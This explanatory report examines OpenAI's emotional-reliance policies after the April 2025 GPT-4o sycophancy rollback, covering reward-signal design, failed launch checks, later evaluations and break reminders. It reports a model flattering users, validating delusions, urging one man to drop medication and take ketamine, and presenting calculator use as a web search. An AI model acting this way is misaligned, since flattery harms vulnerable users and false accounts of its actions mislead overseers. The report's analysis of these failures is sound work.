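# OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance after the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

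## What emotional reliance means and how ChatGPT is updated

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, the American company that makes it, released it in November 2022, and by early 2025 more than 400 million people were using it every week. Most conversations are about practical tasks and carry little emotion. A small share of users talk to it as they would to a friend or partner, and OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for the unhealthy form of this.

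Emotional reliance became a pressing subject for OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Over the next eighteen months, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks, a council of outside experts, new written rules for its models, a safety test for emotional reliance, estimates of how many users show signs of it, and protections for teenagers. In the same period, it retired GPT-4o, pursued growth targets, and made plans for adult content. Judging what the measures achieved requires knowing what OpenAI means by emotional reliance, how the company changes a model that people are already using, and what its researchers had learned about attachment before the April update.

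### Reliance, heavy use, sycophancy and delusion

OpenAI defines emotional reliance in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post on how it trains its models to respond to people in distress. The post distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, and its example of a concerning pattern is a user who seems to have bonded with ChatGPT to the exclusion of other people, and whose offline relationships, well-being or "obligations" suffer as a result. The definition therefore requires both attachment and harm, which excludes someone who enjoys ChatGPT's company but still sees friends and gets to work on time. OpenAI can detect a user writing that they prefer talking to AI over real people (the post's own example), but it sees only the conversation, and most of the harm happens outside it.

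Emotional reliance is not defined by how often a person uses ChatGPT. A translator who keeps the program open nine hours a day may have no attachment to it, while someone who writes for twenty minutes each night but has stopped answering friends may fit the definition well. Researchers study heavy users because heavy use and attachment are correlated, but they measure the two separately. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) uses "affective use" to mean turning to a chatbot out of an emotional need, such as a wish for empathy, and the term implies no harm. "Emotional dependence" is a score on a questionnaire, the Affective Dependence Scale, whose criteria include intense longing for a partner, impaired autonomy and self-deception. "Problematic use" is a score on another questionnaire, which covers the addiction-like symptoms of preoccupation,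 withdrawal and loss of control. OpenAI's emotional reliance is closest to emotional dependence, but the company estimates it from the text of conversations, so findings about the questionnaire score may not apply to it.

Sycophancy is a fault in a model's answers, whereas emotional reliance is a condition of the user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which four former technology officials of US agencies wrote after the April update, describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, for example through answers that only look better to the person judging them. Sycophancy and emotional reliance can occur separately. A model may call a bad business plan brilliant to someone who never returns, and a person can grow attached to a model that contradicts him daily. Still, constant agreement is a plausible reason to return, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025),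 the company's long account of the faulty update, lists emotional over-reliance among the concerns that sycophantic behavior raises.

Delusions, which are fixed false beliefs, are a separate problem. OpenAI groups them with psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and mania (abnormally raised mood and energy), and treats self-harm and suicide as another category. A footnote in its October post adds that some users show signs of more than one category. Georgetown Law retells cases from a *New York Times* investigation in which this seems to have happened. One man suspected that he was living in a false reality. ChatGPT reinforced this suspicion and told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drug and take more ketamine. The account describes sycophancy and delusion, but no attachment to the chatbot. Another man, who had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, entered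 a romantic relationship with the chatbot, behaved erratically, and died after charging at police officers with a knife. These cases show that the problems can occur together, but not how often, and nobody knows how either man would have fared without ChatGPT.

The distinctions matter in practice because fixing one problem may not fix the others. Users might stay just as attached to a model after OpenAI trained it not to flatter them, and a reminder to take a break does not correct a false belief.

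### How OpenAI makes and revises a model

A chat model begins as a base model, a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how the text continues. It can continue a letter or a recipe but has no consistent way of answering people. Post-training gives it one, in two stages that OpenAI describes in its account of sycophancy. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them with reward signals and adjusts the model to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

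The reward signals reflect what OpenAI considers a good answer. They cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it agrees with the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first and shorter account of the faulty update, names the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as one source of information about what users like.

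OpenAI does not publish the weights it gives to these signals, but an example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose an honest critique of a user's novel scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% and approval for 20%, the critique scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training then pushes the model toward flattery. A change in the weights, or an additional approval signal, can therefore make the model more flattering without anyone at the company intending it.

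OpenAI can change a model's behavior without changing its name. Between May 2024, when GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT, and May 2025, it made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For such an update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single candidate model and evaluate it. Changes that look harmless alone may interact once combined. Staff can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. This is fast and requires no retraining.

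The candidate then goes through a series of checks, according to OpenAI's description of the process in May 2025. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts to score it on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff talk to it and judge how it feels, which they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at that time they mostly covered malicious use, and also high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, OpenAI also tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and does red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of people on the old version. OpenAI then releases it to everyone. In April 2025 the full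 release took two days and changed ChatGPT's tone without users having requested it.

Only the A/B test among these checks involved ordinary users, and its measures don't show whether a person returns because the answers were useful or because of an attachment. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring (a model's echoing of the user's tone and feelings), but it said on 2 May 2025 that their work was not yet part of the deployment process.

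### What OpenAI knew in March 2025

Some of that work was already public. On 21 March 2025, five weeks before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies with a joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

To study real use of ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues wrote 25 automatic classifiers, which use a language model to check conversations for particular signs, such as loneliness, affection from the user, or a pet name from the chatbot. Five broad classifiers screened every conversation, and the narrower ones ran only when a related broad one gave a positive result. No human read the text. The researchers applied the classifiers to over 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000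 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. They also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies.

The vast majority of conversations showed no emotional signs. Even among some 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the typical user triggered most classifiers in under 1% of conversations or never. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of these users, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Users who said in the survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more of the signs, which is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real, though the comparison included only about 400 people. Over time, most power users' rates stayed level or fell, while a minority's rose. Phang and colleagues did not attribute the rise to the model, because they knew too little about these users to rule out events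 in their lives as the cause.

The other study was a randomized trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, worked with 981 adults, the ones who finished out of 2,539 recruits, and paid each of them $100. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Chance placed each person in one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation:

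| | Personal topics | Non-personal topics | No set topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | condition 1 | condition 2 | condition 3 |
| Neutral voice | condition 4 | condition 5 | condition 6 |
| Engaging voice | condition 7 | condition 8 | condition 9 |

A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on a treasured memory, and a non-personal one might ask for help with a budget. The engaging and neutral voices had different system prompts, and the engaging one made the chatbot warmer. Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), contact with family and friends (0 to 5), and emotional dependence and problematic use (1 to 5 each). The researchers took baseline measurements of dependence and problematic use only at the end of the first week, so they missed any earlier change.

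At the end, participants were on average less lonely than at the start and also socialized less. People who had used the chatbot longer were lonelier, saw others less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The March text also reported effects of voice and topic, for instance that voice users did better than text users when the analysis held time constant. Those effects deserve little weight now, because a revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. Longer use was still associated with worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

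The null result for the engaging voice bears most directly on whether a warm model does harm, and I expect OpenAI found it reassuring.

This is only slightly reassuring, however. Most participants did little beyond a paid daily task that took a few minutes, and if emotional reliance affects one user in a thousand, a sample of 981 would include about one such person.

The association with longer use does not establish cause, because participants chose how long to talk, although their voice and topic were randomly assigned. Long sessions may leave less time for friends, but lonely people may also seek out long sessions, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both the loneliness and the free time. Phang and colleagues found slight evidence for more than one of these explanations. Participants who socialized less at the outset used the chatbot slightly longer (a correlation of −0.09,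 where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one), and longer use was associated with a larger fall in socializing (−0.217). The second correlation, when squared, accounts for a little under 5% of the variation between people. Yet participants who began with little social contact tended, if anything, to gain some by the end (−0.069). That may only be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back toward the average on a second measurement.

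Fang and colleagues adjusted for how much people socialized at the start, and longer use still predicted less socializing at the end. This is evidence against the simplest reverse explanation, that people who were already isolated used the chatbot more. But something that happened during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week, could still have led people both to socialize less and to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so even the average fall in loneliness has no comparison. To establish whether longer use reduces socializing or the reverse, researchers would also have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot.

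In March 2025, OpenAI had no proof that ChatGPT makes people dependent, but it knew that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of users, which averages conceal, and that the heaviest users reported the most dependence. It also had classifiers for signs of emotional reliance. In the introduction to the paper by Phang and colleagues, its researchers had described "social reward hacking", in which a model exploits social cues, such as sycophancy and mirroring, to raise the ratings that users give it. The April update added a reward signal based on such ratings.

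### Later research and the main dates

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had the comparison group that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. For 21 days, participants were asked to spend at least ten minutes a day either using a companion chatbot or playing word games, and both groups did so on about 6.6 days a week. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants. It also notes that the chatbot users who most wanted connection attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and that people who did so reported larger effects on their interactions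 with other people. A trial of this size could easily have missed a modest average effect, let alone a severe effect on a few people.

Studies disagree on whether heavier chatbot use helps or harms people. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found a larger drop in loneliness among participants who sent more messages, though the result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046) and participants again chose how much to write. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less interaction with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Both findings could be true, since a week of use may affect people differently than a lasting habit. If companionship with a chatbot does lower well-being by reducing human contact, the harm comes mainly from what users stop doing outside the chat, and a classifier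 that analyzes only the chat will detect it poorly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | OpenAI begins to release an update to GPT-4o |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI completes the release |
| 27 April 2025 | OpenAI edits the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins the return to the previous version |
| 29 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI publishes its longer account of the update |
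| 30 July 2025 | Georgetown Law publishes its brief on the update |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model |
| 15 August 2025 | OpenAI releases the GPT-5 version that later serves as its baseline |
| September 2025 | Guingrich and Graziano publish their trial |
| 3 October 2025 | Date in the label of the revised GPT-5 model, gpt-5-oct-3 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI announces that emotional reliance will join its standard safety tests |
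| June 2026 | *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* appears |
| September 2026 | *Living with AI Companions* appears |

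## How the April 2025 update became sycophantic and passed its checks

OpenAI presented the April update as a modest improvement. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April 2025 described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes to make GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the company shared no new benchmark results, because the improvements were hard to quantify.

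### From release to rollback

Users soon began posting screenshots of extravagant praise. VentureBeat (2025) reported that when one user described a joke business selling excrement on sticks, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, and it agreed and said that noticing this showed more self-awareness than most people have, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* A third user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

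People chose these screenshots because they were striking, and at least two of the three users had made up the situation they described, so the examples cannot show how often ChatGPT behaved this way. But OpenAI did confirm the general pattern, and wrote on 2 May that, beyond flattery, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Someone whose anger at a friend is confirmed every time he complains to ChatGPT may lose friends and come to rely on ChatGPT more.

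OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Altman conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. On Tuesday 29 April Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he expected paying users to follow later that day, according to The Decoder. By then some people had used the faulty version for most of five days.

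OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed in the system prompt. Commenting on *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison guessed that the company had deleted an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe", but he had no confirmation. The edit could only have a limited effect. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, told users on Reddit that system prompts are too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully, according to VentureBeat. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix for sycophancy without changes to how companies train their models. The rollback restored an older model, but OpenAI still had to find out what had gone wrong in training the new one.

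### How training came to favor flattery

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality and had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it explained that the update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. Neither account includes a test that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

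The change that OpenAI explained most fully was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings had already played some part in shaping its models, and they were useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with the answer. But users normally rate an answer right after reading it, before they can know whether the advice was any good. Someone who is told that his business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up that evening and lose his savings six months later, and the reward won't reflect that loss.

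Researchers had warned of this for years. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that in 2022 Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that training on human feedback "may actively incentivize" models to remain sycophantic. In 2023 Anthropic found that models predicting which answers people prefer often chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one, according to Georgetown Law. OpenAI could not have known from these studies how strongly its new signal would encourage sycophancy, but it had reason to test for it.

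According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not explain what this signal measures. As with the critique of the novel, the outcome depends on how much weight each signal carries, which a second set of invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. If *w* is approval's share of the weight, the honest reply earns 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, or 0.8 − 0.3*w*. The flattering reply earns 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, or 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The two are equal when 0.6*w* = 0.2, or *w* = 1/3, and the flattering reply earns more when *w* is higher than that.

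| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 33⅓% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Training makes the honest reply more likely when approval has less than a third of the total weight, and the flattering reply more likely when it has more. Near that threshold, a small change in the weights can reverse the direction of training. OpenAI could have crossed it without changing the primary signal. If the primary signal has a weight of one, adding approval signals with a combined weight of more than one half gives approval more than a third of the total.

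In the same example, two changes can pass separate tests but fail together. Suppose approval starts with 20% of the weight and each change adds ten percentage points. With either change alone, approval has 30% of the weight, and the honest reply still scores slightly higher. With both, approval has 40%, and the flattering reply scores higher. A team that tested each change separately would miss the problem. This fits OpenAI's description, though the real update involved many more signals, as well as changes that had nothing to do with weights.

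Memory's role is the least certain part of the explanation. ChatGPT can store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, and the April update changed when it did so. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Stored memories could plausibly have this effect by giving the model more of a user's opinions and hopes to agree with. If so, the effect would be hard to detect with test prompts without any history, and strongest for the people who use ChatGPT most.

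### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but a model can solve equations correctly and still flatter its users. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it at the time. The safety evaluations did not cover it either, because they dealt mostly with malicious users, and sycophancy also occurs in harmless requests, such as asking for feedback on a novel. OpenAI was also developing tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used these mainly to track progress.

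The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI had rewarded the candidate for earning thumbs-up and then judged it partly by how many it earned. The candidate was likely to do well whether it had become more useful or just more flattering, so a favorable result was poor evidence of either. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

People in the trial liked the new version, yet many users complained within days of the full release. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first and find it irritating later, and the trial measured mostly first reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how interactions change over time, which supports this explanation. Or a minority may have intensely disliked the new manner from the start without this showing in the aggregate figures, since an average can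 look good even when some users are unhappy. Jang said that some users enjoyed the outgoing personality and found it useful for brainstorming, while others found it off-putting.

The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Some reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Faced with a choice between the testers' impressions and favorable test results, the company launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model. It wrote a week later that this had been the wrong call. Willison considered the decision to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers the biggest mistake of the episode.

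A *New York Times* investigation is more critical of OpenAI than the company's own account. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone found the candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but the candidate had won its A/B tests because users came back more often. In OpenAI's account, nobody named the problem before launch, and the company lacked a test for it and misread a vague warning. If the team did name it, OpenAI knew what was wrong and released the update anyway, and a better test might have changed little. OpenAI's account calls for some caution because the company was explaining its own error. Both accounts agree, however, that people who had talked to the model had misgivings and that OpenAI gave more weight to the usage numbers.

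The decision to release the update had some justification at the time. Testers' impressions are subjective, and experienced testers probably find something odd in many candidates that turn out fine. A company that stopped for every such impression would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise doubts or how often those doubts prove right, so it's hard to say how much weight a "slightly off" deserved. But OpenAI could have investigated with little effort. A few dozen prompts with bad business plans and mistaken beliefs would probably have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

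OpenAI has acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance played no part in these checks either. The omission mattered mainly for the small group of users, identified in the March 2025 studies, who regularly turned to ChatGPT for emotional support. OpenAI changed the model's tone without checking how the change would affect them, and it did not create a reliance test for launches until October 2025. The research would have done less to catch the praise for silly business ideas, because classifiers that look for loneliness or pet names would have found little in those conversations. In its 2 May account, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

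### What became of the promises

OpenAI made several promises in the two accounts, and its record over the following sixteen months is mixed. It most clearly kept its promise to test for sycophancy before a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model in August, reports that the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real ones and used the score as a reward signal in training. In the invented example, this signal would give the flattering reply a low score.

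OpenAI reported a large reduction in sycophancy from GPT-4o to its GPT-5 models. It tested them on a fixed set of messages that might provoke a sycophantic answer, where lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. Its fast successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a reduction of 64%, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040. OpenAI also sampled answers from early A/B tests with real users and found sycophancy less often with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

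These figures are good evidence that GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o did. They compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of summer 2025, months after the rollback, so they show that the rollback had not eliminated sycophancy, but not how much worse the April version was. For live use, OpenAI gave only relative reductions. A 75% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of answers to 10%, or from 4% to 1%, and the system card does not give the starting rate. A model trained on the score may also learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer recognizes. It could keep subtler forms of agreement, and a test with a similar scorer would miss them. VentureBeat reported that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had raised a related worry in April. He thought that people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model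 was so bad at it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports scores for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't use the card to check whether the improvement of August 2025 has lasted.

OpenAI also promised better offline evaluations and A/B tests, and it has done substantial work on this. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to preview a model on real conversations. Staff take recent conversations, remove identifying details and the old model's last answer, and have the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then count how often the new answers show a given fault. The messages are a sample of ordinary use, so staff do not have to guess which prompts will cause trouble.

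Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such forecasts with what happened after release. Among faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that every fault would stay as common as in the previous model. For one fault, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

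This method would probably have reproduced the April flattery before launch, because the flattery came in response to ordinary messages. But someone would have had to look for it, or an automated search for new faults would have had to flag praise as one. The studies also covered only reasoning models, and GPT-4o was not one. The simulation generates a single answer at a time, so it can't show how weeks of agreement affect a user.

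The A/B tests seem to have improved since April 2025, when they measured approval and use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast chat model, in May 2026, it checked the live trials for undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and found no increase, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Looking for harm in this data is a real advance, though OpenAI is still the only party that can see it.

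OpenAI had planned to let interested users test some updates before launch and give direct feedback. Its release notes up to August 2026 do not mention such an opt-in trial for any update to ChatGPT's everyday chat models. However, the plan applied only "in some cases", and the company may have run small trials without listing them. Trials would also have been an imperfect safeguard, because people who volunteer to test a chatbot are unlikely to resemble the people most at risk from it.

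OpenAI made more progress on a related promise from 29 April, to let users choose among several default personalities. By January 2026 users could select a base style and tone and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emoji. These settings help users who want a warmer companion as well as those who want a more critical assistant.

OpenAI only partly kept its promise to announce even subtle changes and explain the known limitations of each incremental update in its release notes. In June 2025, it warned of unexpected pitch changes and sounds resembling advertisements in an update to ChatGPT's voice feature. But the notes for its Instant model updates in February, March and May 2026 describe changes in tone and list no limitations. In the March entry, for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI wrote that the update "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow, but not what that feedback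 had made worse, which readers might reasonably want to know after April 2025.

OpenAI included some changes in its release notes only after making them. In June 2025 it disclosed a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in the same entry that announced the version's withdrawal. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer, and it explained this in an entry dated 4 February. By then it had discovered that it had also lowered one of the settings by mistake.

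OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' judgments and A/B tests looked good. It is difficult to tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise, because release notes would not mention a launch that staff quietly stopped. The o4-mini episode, five weeks after the promise, is weak evidence that it has not. OpenAI withdrew that version in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected more content flags, so its checks before release had missed the problem.

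By September 2026, OpenAI had a behavioral test that could stop a model before even its own staff used it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" as one of several security measures for a model with dangerous hacking abilities. The alignment results it highlights are mostly about whether Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authority. The promise would be better tested by a model that users love but testers find a little too agreeable, and OpenAI has not publicly described stopping one.

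## Break reminders in long sessions

On 4 August 2025, three months after the rollback, OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT that suggests a break during long sessions. The company announced it in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A reminder based on time is easy to build because it doesn't require the model to recognize such signs, but a student revising for an exam gets the same reminder as a lonely person who can't stop talking to ChatGPT.

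The pop-up has the heading "Just checking in", the text "You’ve been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". According to Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations*, the user has to dismiss the message to continue, so continuing takes one click. *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break* (Kumar, 2025) describes the second button as the way to pause. Its label is odd because it reads like a rating of the conversation. Users can also stop by closing the app, so clicks on the button would be a poor measure of how many people take breaks.

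OpenAI did not publish what triggers a break reminder. The trigger might be minutes, the number of messages, or both, and the count might restart with each new conversation. The company promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they "feel natural and helpful". That is reasonable for a new feature, but without a published threshold, outsiders who see no reminder cannot tell whether it failed to appear or the session was too short. A reminder that feels natural may also be easier to ignore. In 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, Zac Hall compared the feature to similar prompts on video streaming services and social networks, and was skeptical that it would work without seeing data.

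### Personal decisions

OpenAI also announced that day that it would soon change how ChatGPT responds to questions about "high-stakes personal decisions." If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", OpenAI said, ChatGPT should ask questions, weigh pros and cons, and leave the decision to the user rather than answer yes or no.

The change addresses a form of reliance that a timer can't detect, since a person can let ChatGPT decide in a five-minute conversation whether she leaves her partner. The questionnaire in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) covers this form with an item on relying on AI for decisions about important aspects of life, alongside one on emotional attachment.

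There are good reasons for ChatGPT to avoid verdicts. It gets only the user's side of the story, and as 9to5Mac pointed out, a user who dislikes its answer can ask again and get a different one. She may then mistake her own preference for independent advice. But avoiding verdicts could do harm when one option is dangerous. If a woman writes that her boyfriend has choked her, plain advice to get to safety is better than a balanced list of pros and cons, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how ChatGPT should treat such a case. Thinking a decision through also takes more messages than getting a verdict, and someone who already brings every worry to ChatGPT may find patient questions more attractive than answers.

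### More frequent reminders for teenagers

OpenAI said in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (16 July 2026) that teenagers who spend extended time in ChatGPT would now get break reminders more often, but it gave no interval. A month later it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it switches on for accounts it believes belong to people under 18. These combine break reminders with cues that "consistently identify ChatGPT as AI" (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections*, a reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours. No interval for adults has been published, so it is impossible to say how much more often teenagers get reminders.

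As CNN reported it, the rule adds up use over a period, so reminders should still reach a teenager who repeatedly closes and reopens the app. The limit is still generous, because someone who used ChatGPT for 29 minutes of every hour would reach only 87 minutes in any three hours and could use it for more than seven hours in a 15-hour day without seeing a reminder.

The statement that ChatGPT is an AI probably adds little. Few teenagers are likely to believe they are talking to a person, and people can grow attached to something they know is a program. Guingrich and Graziano's trial gives some reason to discourage users from thinking of a chatbot as human, but one line in a pop-up may have little effect after an hour and a half of friendly conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend when teenagers treat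 it like a person.

The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Its testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared at about 90 minutes and seemed to depend on the length of a single conversation rather than total use that day.

The small number of reminders means little by itself, because reminders depend on time and a tester can send many prompts in short conversations. In one set of tests, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, and an hour is too short to trigger a reminder. It matters more that the timer appears to be tied to a single conversation. If it restarts with every new chat, a teenager who opens one for each topic could talk all evening without a reminder. That would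 also conflict with the rule CNN reported, although two reminders are too few to establish how the timer works.

OpenAI rejected the whole assessment. It said that most of the testing might have taken place before parental controls were fully activated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The institute replied that it had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. OpenAI's objection is relevant to parental alerts, which require linked accounts and can take hours to activate. It applies much less to the finding on break reminders, which OpenAI describes as part of the teen experience whether or not a parent has linked an account.

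### What OpenAI's figure can show

On 7 October 2026, the day the assessment appeared, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. In nearly half of teenagers' conversations that showed a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to The Straits Times.

The figure may overstate the reminder's effect, because some teenagers may have been about to leave anyway after 90 minutes. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with similar conversations of the same length in which no reminder appeared.

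A simple model shows how much the reminder's estimated effect depends on the missing number. Assume that without a reminder, a conversation that has reached 90 minutes would continue for another *m* minutes on average, and that its chance of ending stays the same from minute to minute. The share that would end within five minutes is then 1 − e^(−5/*m*). If "nearly half" means 48%, the reminder's effect is 48% minus that share. The values of *m* below are invented.

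| Average time remaining without a reminder | Would end within five minutes anyway | Effect of the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 39% | 9 percentage points |
| 20 minutes | 22% | 26 percentage points |
| 30 minutes | 15% | 33 percentage points |
| 60 minutes | 8% | 40 percentage points |

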